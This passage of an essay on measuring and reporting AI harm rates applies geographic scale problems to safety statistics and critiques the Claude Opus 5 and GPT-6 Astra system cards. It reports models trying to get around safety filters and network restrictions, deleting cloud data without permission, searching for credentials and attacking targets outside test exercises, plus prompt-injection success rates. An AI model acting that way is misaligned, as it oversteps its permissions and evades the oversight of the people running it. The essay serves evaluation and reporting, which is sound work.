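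A developer therefore needs separate figures for random and chosen prompts. For misuse, a useful figure is how often skilled attackers succeed within a stated number of tries or hours. Chosen prompts can also become part of ordinary use. If word of the hot spot spread and 1% of all conversations moved there, the pooled rate would rise from 0.01% to about 0.11%, even though the model hadn't changed.

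Ordinary users can also have risks far from the average. A carer who asks only about doses in the less common language faces a 10% risk in every conversation, while someone who does so in one conversation in ten faces an average risk of 1%. *The Neighborhood Effect Averaging Problem (NEAP)* describes the same pattern in health geography. People who live in heavily exposed neighbourhoods tend to meet lower exposures elsewhere during the day, so their total exposure is closer to the average than their exposure at home.

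Crime maps are a partial exception to the contrast with geography, because burglars choose their targets too.

### Some risks grow with use

Merging groups and adding conversations both make the numbers larger, but they have different effects:

| Quantity | Merging ten groups into one | Ten times as many conversations of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled rate | Unchanged | About the same |
| Highest group rate | Falls or stays the same | Closer to the true rate |
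| Worst-prompt risk | Unchanged | Rises or stays the same |
| Number of failures | Unchanged | About ten times as many |
| Chance of at least one failure | Unchanged | Rises |

Geographers who study the scale effect merge areas while the population stays fixed. But a successful chatbot gains users, who send more prompts, so its average harm rate can stay flat while its worst cases get worse. Forecasts of worst-prompt risk therefore have to state the number of prompts.

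Angell and colleagues give the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million risk of a harmful output. On average, the model would produce one harmful output a day. The chance of at least one would be about 63% on a given day and 99.9% over a week.

For harms that should almost never happen, the developer should set a limit on the expected number of failures and work out the allowed rate from that. At a million conversations a month, a limit of one expected failure a year requires a rate no higher than one in 12 million. If use grows tenfold, the rate has to fall to one in 120 million.

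### Models and users change

A city's streets change little between censuses, but a developer can replace a model within months. An update may remove some hot spots and create others, so the developer can use a list of last year's worst topics to choose what to retest, but not to determine where the new model fails.

Users change as well, and a shift in what they ask can hide an improvement. Suppose a new model halves the harm rate of the dose conversations to 5%, but their share of use triples to 0.3%. The pooled rate rises from 0.01% to 0.015%, although the new model is safer. To separate the two effects, the developer can apply the new rates to the old mix of use:

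$$R_{\text{adjusted}} = \sum_g w_g^{\text{old}}\, r_g^{\text{new}}$$

Here $w_g^{\text{old}}$ is each group's old share of conversations. The adjusted rate is 0.005%, half the original. Epidemiologists make the same kind of adjustment when they compare death rates in populations with different age distributions.

The groups have to stay the same for this to work. When the U.S. Census Bureau compared population densities in 2000 and 2010, it used the 2010 tract boundaries for both years. A developer that has changed its topic categories can similarly sort its old conversations into the new categories, if it has kept those conversations.

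### Harms differ in severity

A harm rate counts an insulting joke and a fatal dose as one failure each. A developer could give each case a loss, such as 1 point for a minor harm and 100 for a severe one, and report the average loss. But the average doesn't show whether the loss comes from many minor harms or a few severe ones.

Expected loss in the worst share of cases measures this. It is also known as expected shortfall or conditional value at risk. If $N$ cases are in order from the highest loss $L_{(1)}$ to the lowest, the expected loss in the worst share $q$ is

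$$E_q = \frac{1}{qN}\sum_{i=1}^{qN} L_{(i)}$$

Suppose three systems each have 10,000 conversations and a total loss of 100 points:

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| Loss per failure | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Harm rate | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Average loss | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Average loss in worst 1% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average loss in worst 0.1% | 1 | 10 | 10 |
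| Average loss in worst 0.01% | 1 | 10 | 100 |

System C has the lowest harm rate but the only severe failure. Measuring the worst 1% of conversations doesn't distinguish the systems, and only the worst 0.01% separates B from C. The choice of share therefore affects the comparison much as group size does, so the developer should fix it in advance. A very small share gives a noisy estimate, since 0.01% of 10,000 conversations is a single conversation. The developer should calculate the measure from individual cases, because averaging within groups first would dilute the worst ones.

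*SHARP* applies this measure to 11 models and 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three language models judged each response for bias, fairness, ethics and reliability, and the method combined their scores into a single risk score. Two of the judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also among the 11 models tested. The main result for each model is its average risk score on the worst 5% of prompts (about 45 prompts).

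According to the paper, models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in the tail, but the published scores for whole models differ much less. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 0.463 and 0.449, with worst-5% scores of 3.50 and 3.78. The 11 models rank in the same order by average and by tail, except that these two swap places, so the tail measure would rarely have changed a choice between models here.

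The scores do show differences in concentration. The worst 5% of prompts accounted for just over half of the total score for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safest model, but only about a fifth for Llama 3.1 405B, the riskiest. These shares are rough because *SHARP* treats its scores as reliable for ranking but not as measured amounts of real harm.

Averaging losses requires a scale on which 100 points is a hundred times as bad as one. Many severity scales don't meet this requirement. *Safe for Whom?* (2025), for example, scores the likelihood and severity of harm separately, each from 1 to 7. The likelihood score depends on the user, so advice to take on a large debt gets a 7 for someone with no income. Keeping the two scores apart is sensible, because multiplying them would give a 7 to both a nearly certain but trivial harm and a very unlikely catastrophe.

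### Geography's own tools for concentration

A geographer could reply that most of these objections apply only to maps of area averages. Geographers and researchers in neighbouring fields have studied concentration for decades. Epidemiologists use scan statistics to look for disease clusters, and criminologists who map individual streets typically find that a few percent of them account for about half of a city's crime. Some criminologists also weight crimes by the prison sentences they carry to account for severity.

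The objection about sampling is also weaker when the comparison is with mining, because a geologist sees only a tiny part of a deposit through drill cores and must infer the rest, much as a tester sees only a tiny part of the possible prompts. But the geologist can use physical distance to make that inference, and the deposit doesn't change when people learn where the gold is.

#### Change of support

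Geostatisticians call the size, shape and orientation of a measured unit its support. Averaging measurements over larger units creates a new variable with different statistical properties. The change of support problem is to work out how those properties change. Gotway Crawford and Young trace it to the task of predicting the average metal content of large blocks of rock from thin drill cores. They regard the modifiable areal unit problem as geographers' name for this problem.

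In a hypothetical deposit, 5% of core samples contain 20 grams of gold per tonne and the rest contain none, for an average of 1 gram. The mine makes money only on blocks with more than 5 grams per tonne. Although 5% of the cores exceed that grade, the share of blocks that do depends on how the gold is distributed. If each block is as large as 1,000 cores and the gold is scattered at random, nearly every block will contain about 1 gram per tonne and none will be profitable. If the gold is in veins as large as whole blocks, 5% of the blocks will be profitable. The geologist therefore needs to know how similar nearby rock is, which the semivariogram measures, before converting core results into block results.

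If 5% of prompts have a harm risk above 1%, the share of topics or users with a risk above 1% could be much higher or lower. The developer has to measure that share directly or estimate how strongly risk clusters.

Going from large units to small ones is harder, because many patterns within an area give the same average. Zhukov, Byers and colleagues (2023), in *Integrating Data Across Misaligned Spatial Units*, tested several conversion methods on election data. Errors were smallest when small units fitted neatly inside larger ones and the researchers merged them, and largest when they split large units whose boundaries didn't match the small ones. They propose a measure of fit:

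$$RN = \frac{1}{N_S}\sum_i \sum_j \left(\frac{a_{ij}}{a_i}\right)^2$$

$N_S$ is the number of original units, $a_i$ is the area of original unit $i$, and $a_{ij}$ is the area of the part of that unit inside new unit $j$. The score is 1 if no original unit is split. In the US state of Georgia, the score was 0.98 for converting voting precincts into congressional districts, and between 0.01 and 0.05 for converting districts or a hexagonal grid into precincts.

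A developer could use conversation counts instead of areas. If every old topic category split evenly between two new ones, the score would be 0.5, which would indicate that the old rates can't be converted reliably. Zhukov and colleagues note that the problem has no general solution, but a developer who keeps a label for each conversation can usually avoid it by recounting.

#### Population-weighted density

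Ordinary population density divides the number of people by the land area, so it includes land where nobody lives. Population-weighted density is the average, over all residents, of the density of each resident's census tract:

$$D = \frac{\sum_i P_i d_i}{\sum_i P_i}$$

$P_i$ and $d_i$ are the population and density of tract $i$. The U.S. Census Bureau's figures for 2010 show how much the two measures can differ (the ordinary densities of the metropolitan areas follow from its population and land figures):

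| Area | Ordinary density (people per square mile) | Population-weighted density |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 87 | 5,369 |
| New York metropolitan area | 2,826 | 31,251 |
| Los Angeles metropolitan area | 2,646 | 12,114 |

New York and Los Angeles have almost the same ordinary density, but a typical New York resident lives in a tract about 2.6 times as dense as a typical Los Angeles resident's, because New York's population is more concentrated. Ordinary density and weighted density, which reflects the tract a typical resident lives in, can even move in opposite directions. New York's population grew by 3.1% between 2000 and 2010, while its weighted density fell by 432 people per square mile, presumably because less crowded tracts grew faster.

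The counterpart for AI is the harm rate of the group in which a typical failure occurs. If group $g$ has $k_g$ failures, this failure-weighted rate is

$$F = \frac{\sum_g k_g r_g}{\sum_g k_g}$$

In the example of a million conversations in 1,000 equal groups, the pooled rate is 0.01% however the 100 failures are distributed. If they are all in one group, $F$ is 10%. If they are scattered at random, $F$ is about 0.11%, which is still 11 times the pooled rate because each failure raises the rate of its own group. This effect hardly matters for population density because a tract has thousands of residents.

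The developer can remove this bias by leaving each failure out when calculating its group's failure rate, which means replacing $r_g$ with $(k_g - 1)/(n_g - 1)$. This gives 9.9% for the concentrated failures and about 0.01% for the scattered ones. Rerunning failed prompts to see how many fail again applies the same idea, with each prompt as its own group.

Both versions still depend on group size. If the developer merged the bad group with nine clean ones, $F$ would drop to 1%, just as New York's weighted density would fall if the Census Bureau used larger tracts.

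### Whether there is a correct unit

Geographers often have no natural unit of measurement. Unemployment, for example, doesn't have to be measured by tract or by zip code. In AI evaluation, the person harmed is a plausible natural unit. Counting people makes sense for emotional dependence or bad medical advice, and it fits well with how *Safe for Whom?* judges an answer, by its effect on a particular user.

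Counting harm by person is harder when the people harmed aren't the users. A developer can't identify the victims of a weapon made with a chatbot's help or the readers of a false product description, so attempts and responses remain better units in those cases. Even when the harm is directly to users, logs record accounts, which several people may share.

Treating each person as a case also doesn't settle how to group people. Saxena and colleagues recommend checking results across several plausible sets of boundaries and scales. Lee and colleagues consider this second best, because researchers can dismiss contrary results from other units only if they have a good reason for using one. In their example, research links killings in Mexico to whether a municipality's local and state governments are politically aligned. The municipality is the right unit for this research because local political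 control belongs to municipalities. Research that links killings to income inequality without specifying a mechanism has no such reason to prefer municipalities.

A developer can often make the same kind of argument. If a safety filter uses a separate model for each language, it is natural to group its failures by language. If a faulty update was live for 16 hours, the natural period to measure is those 16 hours. Getting the same result across other groupings is weaker evidence, because failures in one rare language could be hidden when results are grouped by age, app version or policy category, and all three groupings would show no problem.

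When the cause is unknown, the developer has no strong reason to prefer one grouping and should try several. This is most informative when only a few groupings are plausible, as Lee and colleagues point out, because agreement between two out of hundreds is little evidence about the rest. If one grouping reveals a hot spot, the developer can look for a cause there and use that cause to justify the grouping in later tests.

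## Writing and checking a harm-rate report

A developer that has chosen its cases, groups and time window should publish those choices along with the harm rate. Otherwise readers can't tell a safe system from a flattering way of counting. Each line of this template prevents a particular mistake:

| Line | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| Case | Comparing a rate per response with a rate per user |
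| Failures and cases, as counts, with the definition of a failure | Trusting a percentage that nobody can recalculate |
| How the developer selected the cases | Taking a rate on difficult prompts for the rate in ordinary use, or the reverse |
| Pooled rate with its 95% interval | Mistaking chance for a real change |
| Worst groups, with the failures, cases and users in each | Overlooking a hot spot, or seeing one where a single user had a bad week |
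| Share of failures from the worst 1% of groups, with the share expected by chance | Assuming that failures are evenly spread |
| Worst short period | Overlooking a brief fault that a long average dilutes |
| Any-failure rate per user | Misjudging how many people the failures reached |
| Smallest rate the test could detect | Reading "none found" as "none exist" |

The developer should choose the case, the groups and the length of the short period before seeing any results. A test without real users has no worst day and no rate per user, so its report can omit those two lines.

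### One chatbot, reported twice

The developer of an invented chatbot could summarise three months in one line: "From April to June, 0.024% of conversations included a harmful answer." The full report on the same data would look like this:

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case | One conversation |
| Failures and cases | 240 of 1,000,000 conversations. A failure is an answer that could cause injury or serious financial loss if the user followed it. Reviewers confirmed all 240. The automated grader that picks conversations for review catches about 90% of failures. |
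| Selection | Every conversation of 40,000 users, drawn at random from all users active in the quarter |
| Pooled rate | 0.024% (95% interval: 0.018% to 0.030%) |
| Worst groups, out of 1,000 combinations of language and topic | Medicine doses in Swahili: 150 of 1,500 conversations (10%), 30 users. Loans in Polish: 5 of 800 (0.6%), one user. |
| Share from the worst ten groups | 185 of 240 failures (77%), compared with about 23% by chance |
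| Worst day | May 12: 42 of 11,000 conversations (0.38%), 40 of them because of a faulty update. By chance, the worst day would have seven or eight. |
| Users with at least one failure | 96 of 40,000 (0.24%), with an average of 25 conversations per user |
| Smallest detectable rate | 0.00033% across all conversations, or 0.33% in a group of 1,000 |

Someone who read only the first version might conclude that every conversation carries a risk of about one in 4,200. The full report shows two unrelated problems, one with a single topic in a single language and one with an update that the developer has presumably withdrawn. Apart from those, 50 of roughly 998,000 conversations failed, or about one in 20,000.

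The interval is wider than a simple calculation would suggest. If all 240 failures were independent, the interval would run from 0.021% to 0.027%. But 36 users had five failures each and the other 60 had one each, so the total depends heavily on which users the developer happened to sample. With $K$ failures in $N$ conversations, and $k_u$ failures for user $u$, an approximate interval for rare failures is

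$$\frac{K \pm 1.96\sqrt{\sum_u k_u^2}}{N}$$

The sum is $60 \times 1^2 + 36 \times 5^2 = 960$, four times the 240 that independent failures would give, so the interval is twice as wide. It covers only sampling error and can't predict the next quarter's harm rate, because that quarter may have no faulty update.

The chance figure in the sixth line also accounts for repeated failures involving the same user. To calculate it, the developer shuffles the failures among the groups but keeps each user's failures together. Shuffling them one by one would put only about 9% in the worst ten groups, which would exaggerate how unusual the real 77% is.

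The smallest detectable rate comes from the rule of three, adjusted for the 10% of failures that the grader misses. The rule assumes that failures occur independently across conversations. A fault that occurs only for certain users, but every time for them, could affect one user in 13,000 and still have a 5% chance of being absent from a sample of 40,000.

### Claude Opus 5

AI companies publish most of their harm rates in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) gives a "harmless response rate" of 96.34% for single harmful requests sent through the API, the interface other companies use to build on the model. The other 3.66% of responses helped with the requested harm. On claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat service, the harm rate was 1.46%.

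The API figure averages over 16 policy areas, seven languages and two settings, with and without reasoning before the model answers. The claude.ai figure includes only the setting with reasoning, so the gap between the two rates combines the effect of claude.ai's safety instructions with any effect of the reasoning.

Anthropic also publishes separate results for several sensitive subjects. Converted to failure rates, they are:

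| Test | API | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Single requests, all 16 areas | 3.66% (±0.16) | 1.46% (±0.14) |
| Single requests, child safety | 0% | 0% |
| Single requests, suicide and self-harm | 0.72% (±0.20) | 0% |
| Single requests, disordered eating | 3.11% (±0.56) | 0.33% (±0.25) |
| Whole conversations, child safety | 14% (±4) | 1% (±2) |
| Whole conversations, suicide and self-harm | 31% (±9) | 10% (±9) |
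| Whole conversations, election integrity | 9% (±4) | 9% (±5) |

For suicide and self-harm, the failure rate through the API is 0.72% for single requests and 31% for whole conversations. Part of the difference arises because one bad answer is enough to fail a whole conversation. The test material also differs. In the conversations, a simulated user follows a script written by Anthropic's policy experts. Neither rate describes ordinary use, but a reader who saw only the single-request rate would not know that long conversations were a weakness.

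The published figures are consistent with failures being concentrated in one area or language. Suppose that all 16 areas have the same number of prompts and that the three areas in the table are among them. The average failure rate in the other 13 is then 4.2%. The model could fail at close to that rate in all 13, or it could fail on 55% of the prompts in one and none in the rest. Anthropic names illegal substances as one of two areas that made Opus 5 do worse than recent models, but gives no rate for it. The tables have no rates by language either, and every failure could be in a single language if the model failed on about a quarter of the prompts in that language.

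The number of prompts behind the 3.66% is also missing, and the ±0.16 isn't defined in the caption. If the responses are independent, there were about 53,000 of them if the ±0.16 is a 95% interval, or about 14,000 if it is one standard error.

In a test of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the company ran each of 61 malicious requests ten times, and Opus 5 refused 89% of the time. The roughly 67 failures could come from seven requests that the model almost always accepts or from all 61 at about one failure each. The margin of error would be about ±2.5 percentage points if every request carried the same risk and nearly ±8 if a few requests always failed. Anthropic already has ten results per request, so it could show which case applies by publishing how many requests failed once, twice and so on.

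The new election test has the same gap. It runs 12 scenarios ten times each, so a 9% failure rate is about 11 of 120 conversations. One scenario that failed all ten times would account for nearly all of them.

Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's use of the model produced a much smaller figure. Attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions, along with rarer attempts to gain illegitimate access to a service, occurred in "fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions". Each case here is one completion, a single output of the model. If a task takes 200 completions, a rate just under 0.01% could mean that almost 2% of tasks included such an attempt, or far fewer if some tasks included many attempts.

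The card has several strengths. Anthropic reports intervals for most of its harm tests, retests older models on the current prompts, and tests the model without the extra filters it uses in production. It also measures refusals of harmless requests (0.09% through the API), since a model could reach a harm rate of zero by refusing everything. Its reviewers note that in several areas, failures were concentrated in requests framed as fiction, role-play or a mock-up. Adding a harm rate for those requests would make the warning far more useful to companies building on the model.

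### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* with the model in September 2026. As in earlier tests, OpenAI built its main harm test from real conversations that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Testing on deliberately hard prompts is sensible because a random sample of ordinary conversations might contain too few failures to compare two models. Publishing the warning next to the results is also good practice.

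However, choosing prompts on which old models failed favours the new one. Suppose two models each fail on 1% of all prompts, but on different prompts. On a test made only of the old model's failures, the old model would score 0% and the new one 100%, although they are equally safe. OpenAI acknowledges a similar bias in its test of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), where the attacks were designed to break its earlier models. As a check on its own training, it took half the attacks from an attacker it had not used to train Astra. It also gives 95% intervals for these results.

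OpenAI reports how often the model withstands all of a given number of attempts by attackers who can adapt. Gray Swan, an outside company, ran a similar test using instructions hidden in web pages or files that an AI agent reads. Attacks succeeded within 15 attempts in 8.5% of scenarios for Astra, compared with 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also plots the rates for one and ten attempts, which helps show whether failures are concentrated in a few scenarios. Astra's rate for one attempt would be about 0.6% if every scenario carried the same risk, but 8.5% if a few scenarios always failed and the rest never did.

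The clearest numbers in the card come from simulated work. OpenAI used its deployment simulation method to have both models continue 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff. A monitoring model flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without permission, 34 times for Astra (0.063%) and 73 times for Sol (0.135%). OpenAI published the counts, so readers can calculate the uncertainty. Astra's rate is 53% lower than Sol's, with a 95% interval of roughly 30% to 69% if the flags are independent. The counts don't show whether Astra's 34 flags came from 34 projects or from one, and some flags may be false alarms.

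OpenAI separates these flags by severity and reports that Astra had fewer flags overall but more for searching for credentials, such as passwords and access keys. *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI's short public summary of the card, gives the same result as "roughly half as many flags" in more than 54,000 tasks. Readers can't tell whether that means 34 flags instead of 73 or 3,400 instead of 7,300.

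Another table in the card divides harmful outcomes in simulated office work by type. With the instructions that users get by default, Astra's overall rate was 3.0%, and its rates by type ranged from 0.0% for destructive actions to 4.5% for leaking data. Those instructions, which tell the model when to ask for approval, cut unauthorised transactions from 6.8% to 4.3%. Data leaks went from 4.3% to 4.5%, which could easily be chance. The table has no counts, so a reader can't calculate an interval for a rate of 0.0%. Sol's rate of 0.2% for circumventing restrictions implies at least 400 tasks, because one failure in fewer tasks would round to a higher figure. If Astra had only 400 tasks, its 0.0% for circumventing restrictions would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.75%.

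The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to be available by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, the model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When the instructions ruled it out more explicitly, the model did so in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%). Averaging all the runs would hide this difference, because the pooled rate of 6.2% is about half the rate with the first wording and about 15 times the rate with the second.

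### The two cards against the template

The table compares the main single-request test for Opus 5 with the simulated coding tasks for Astra:

| Line | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Case | One response | The final turn of one task |
| Counts | Percentages only | 34 of 54,218 |
| Selection | Harmful requests in 16 areas and seven languages | Past tasks from OpenAI staff |
| Interval | ±0.16 points | None, but readers can calculate one |
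| Groups | Rates for a few areas | Rates by severity |
| Share from the worst 1% of groups | Not given | Not given |
| Smallest detectable rate | Not given | Not given |

Neither test has real users, so it would be unfair to mark either company down for omitting the worst day and the rate per user. Those figures belong in reports on actual use. Companies can publish rates by user and by message, as OpenAI did earlier for sensitive conversations.

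Anthropic's and OpenAI's rates are not comparable even when they cover the same subject. For long conversations about self-harm, Anthropic counts the share of conversations in which every response was appropriate, while OpenAI counts the share of messages that were safe. If 98% of a model's messages are safe and failures are independent, the model would score 98% by OpenAI's method but 82% by Anthropic's on ten-message conversations.

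Both companies have published newer cards since. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, describes the model as "broadly comparable" to Opus 5 on the standard safety tests. Within that average, the model improved in conversations about biological weapons and got worse in conversations about surveillance and influence operations. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed in November, as did a card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) goes through the latter card section by section.

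### A review of 210 safety benchmarks

The gaps in these cards are common among published safety tests. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 such benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* They coded each one by hand for which risks it covers, how it expresses risk as a number, and how it connects that number to harm in the world.

| Feature | Benchmarks | Share |
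|---|---|---|
| Tests only risks that are already known and defined | 170 | 81% |
| Relies mainly or only on a pass-or-fail rate | 166 | 79% |
| Distinguishes levels of severity | 36 | 17% |
| Gives a principled reason for those levels | 14 | 7% |
| Uses single exchanges rather than conversations | 143 | 68% |
| Uses a fixed set of test data | 186 | 89% |
| Acknowledges uncertainty | 198 | 94% |
| Specifies which risks it leaves out | 72 | 34% |

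Most of the benchmarks in the 94% mention uncertainty only in a disclaimer, so that figure is less encouraging than it looks. Only two of the 210 benchmarks included a search for unanticipated risks. Yu and colleagues call their counts indicative because hand coding involves judgement, but a few misclassified benchmarks would barely change a figure like 166 out of 210.

Their case for probabilistic measures starts from safety engineering, where risk combines how likely a failure is with how bad it would be. A pass-or-fail rate on test prompts measures neither. It is the frequency of failure on whichever prompts the benchmark's designers chose, and they usually report it without an interval. Yu and colleagues suggest weighting it by how common such prompts are in real use:

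$$\text{exposure} = (1 - \text{refusal rate}) \times \text{prevalence}$$

For the model Claude 3 Haiku, they combined refusal rates from a benchmark with prevalences from the WildChat collection. The model refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful ones, so it failed about twice as often on the second kind. Hateful requests were also nearly three times as common. The estimated exposure is therefore about 0.001% of all queries for self-harm and 0.007% for hate, a sixfold difference. (Their results for violence and sexual content match the formula only if the prevalences in the published table are swapped, so it is unclear which of those two has the higher exposure.)

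Yu and colleagues also estimate legal costs. They multiply a 0.6% failure rate on copyright tests, the 1% share of queries that are relevant, a 0.2% chance that a violation leads to a claim, 3.6 million queries a year and about $31,600 per claim. The result is roughly $14,000 a year, which they round to the nearest power of ten. The inputs are rough, but they state each one, so a critic can replace any of them.

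Weighting by exposure can also change what a comparison means. In a trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate responses in 12.5% of scenarios about suicide attempts, but the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times higher for GPT-5.6 Sol. This was largely because Yu and colleagues assumed that far more teenagers use ChatGPT. The burden estimate helps a health agency decide where to act first, but it gives parents no reason to think one model is safer than the other.

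These measures correct the weights in an average, but the result is still an average, so a developer who adopts them also needs the template's tail lines.

### The case for a single number

Developers have good reasons to publish a single headline rate. Readers can compare it across models and follow it over time. It is stable because it draws on all the data, and it reveals nothing about small groups of users. It also prevents developers and critics from singling out the topics that suit their case. Developers who publish more rates may face more criticism, since hostile readers have more chances to find a bad one.

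Anthropic's figures support the first two arguments. The harm rate for single requests through the API rose from 2.54% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 3.66% for Opus 5, far more than the margins of error. Anthropic reports that the rate rose again, slightly, for Opus 5.5. A reader can see this increase in one column of a table, but the conversation tests, with margins of up to nine points, could easily have missed such a small change.

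But that comparison works only because Anthropic retested the older model on the current prompts. Anthropic warns that its results differ from those in earlier cards because the tests have changed, and OpenAI says that readers should generally not compare scores across cards. A headline rate is much less comparable than it appears unless it is reported with its case, selection and test version. The results for individual categories also show where the decline occurred, which for Opus 5 was mainly in illegal substances and disordered eating.

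Some failures are too narrow to move a headline rate. Before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, the biosecurity group SecureBio tested an early version with its external biological filters switched off. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), this version rarely refused requests in one benchmark about evading biological screening, although earlier models had refused them. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all of them. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so users were probably never exposed. The fault might have looked like noise in an average over thousands of prompts on all subjects.

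Privacy is a reason to withhold results for small groups, but a developer can still report the share of failures from the worst 1% of groups, because that figure doesn't identify any group or person. The objection that groups give a developer more freedom to choose what to report is harder to answer, because it is true, but fixing the groups in advance removes most of that freedom. A single number also hides choices, since the developer of the hypothetical chatbot could report either 0.024% of conversations or 0.24% of users.

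A report should therefore still open with the pooled rate, but it should include other numbers too. If there is room for only one more, the best choice is probably the share of failures that come from the worst 1% of groups, because readers can use it to judge whether the average describes anybody's actual risk.

### How tail figures mislead

Tail figures are easier to abuse than averages. Suppose the invented chatbot had no hot spots, and its 240 failures fell independently across 1,000 groups of 1,000 conversations. At least one group would still have about an 85% chance of showing three or more failures, a rate of at least 0.3%, or more than 12 times the average. A critic could publish that group's rate as a scandal. The developer could promise to fix it, do nothing, and have a 79% chance of no failures there in the next quarter. Collecting new cases from the same group before any fix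 would show that both claims were unfounded. Shrinkage would also move the 0.3% most of the way back towards the average.

The share of failures from the worst 1% of groups can mislead in a similar way. If a developer split the million conversations into 100,000 groups of ten, the worst 1% would be 1,000 groups. Since 240 failures can't fall in more than 240 groups, that 1% would contain every failure, however scattered they were. The statement "All failures came from 1% of topics" would be true, but it wouldn't show that failures were concentrated. The template therefore includes the share expected by chance, which here would also be 100%.

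A developer can hide a real hot spot by setting a minimum group size after seeing the results. The Swahili dose group has 1,500 conversations, so a rule that lists only groups with at least 2,000 would remove it from the report. The rule would look like ordinary statistical caution. Readers should be suspicious of a minimum that differs from the one in the previous report or has no stated reason.

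Ranking developers by the harm rate in their worst group also rewards those that look less closely. A company that sorts its conversations into 10,000 narrow groups will usually find a higher worst rate than one that uses 100 broad groups, even if their systems are equally safe. It would be fairer for a regulator to require the same list of groups from every company, with a common minimum size, and let companies report high rates in narrower groups separately.

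Even an accurate tail figure is easy to quote out of context. Someone could quote the invented report as finding that "one in ten answers was dangerous", when that rate applies only to Swahili dose questions, which made up 0.15% of conversations. Printing the counts next to the rate, as in "150 of 1,500 conversations, out of 1,000,000 in total", makes this mistake harder to make.
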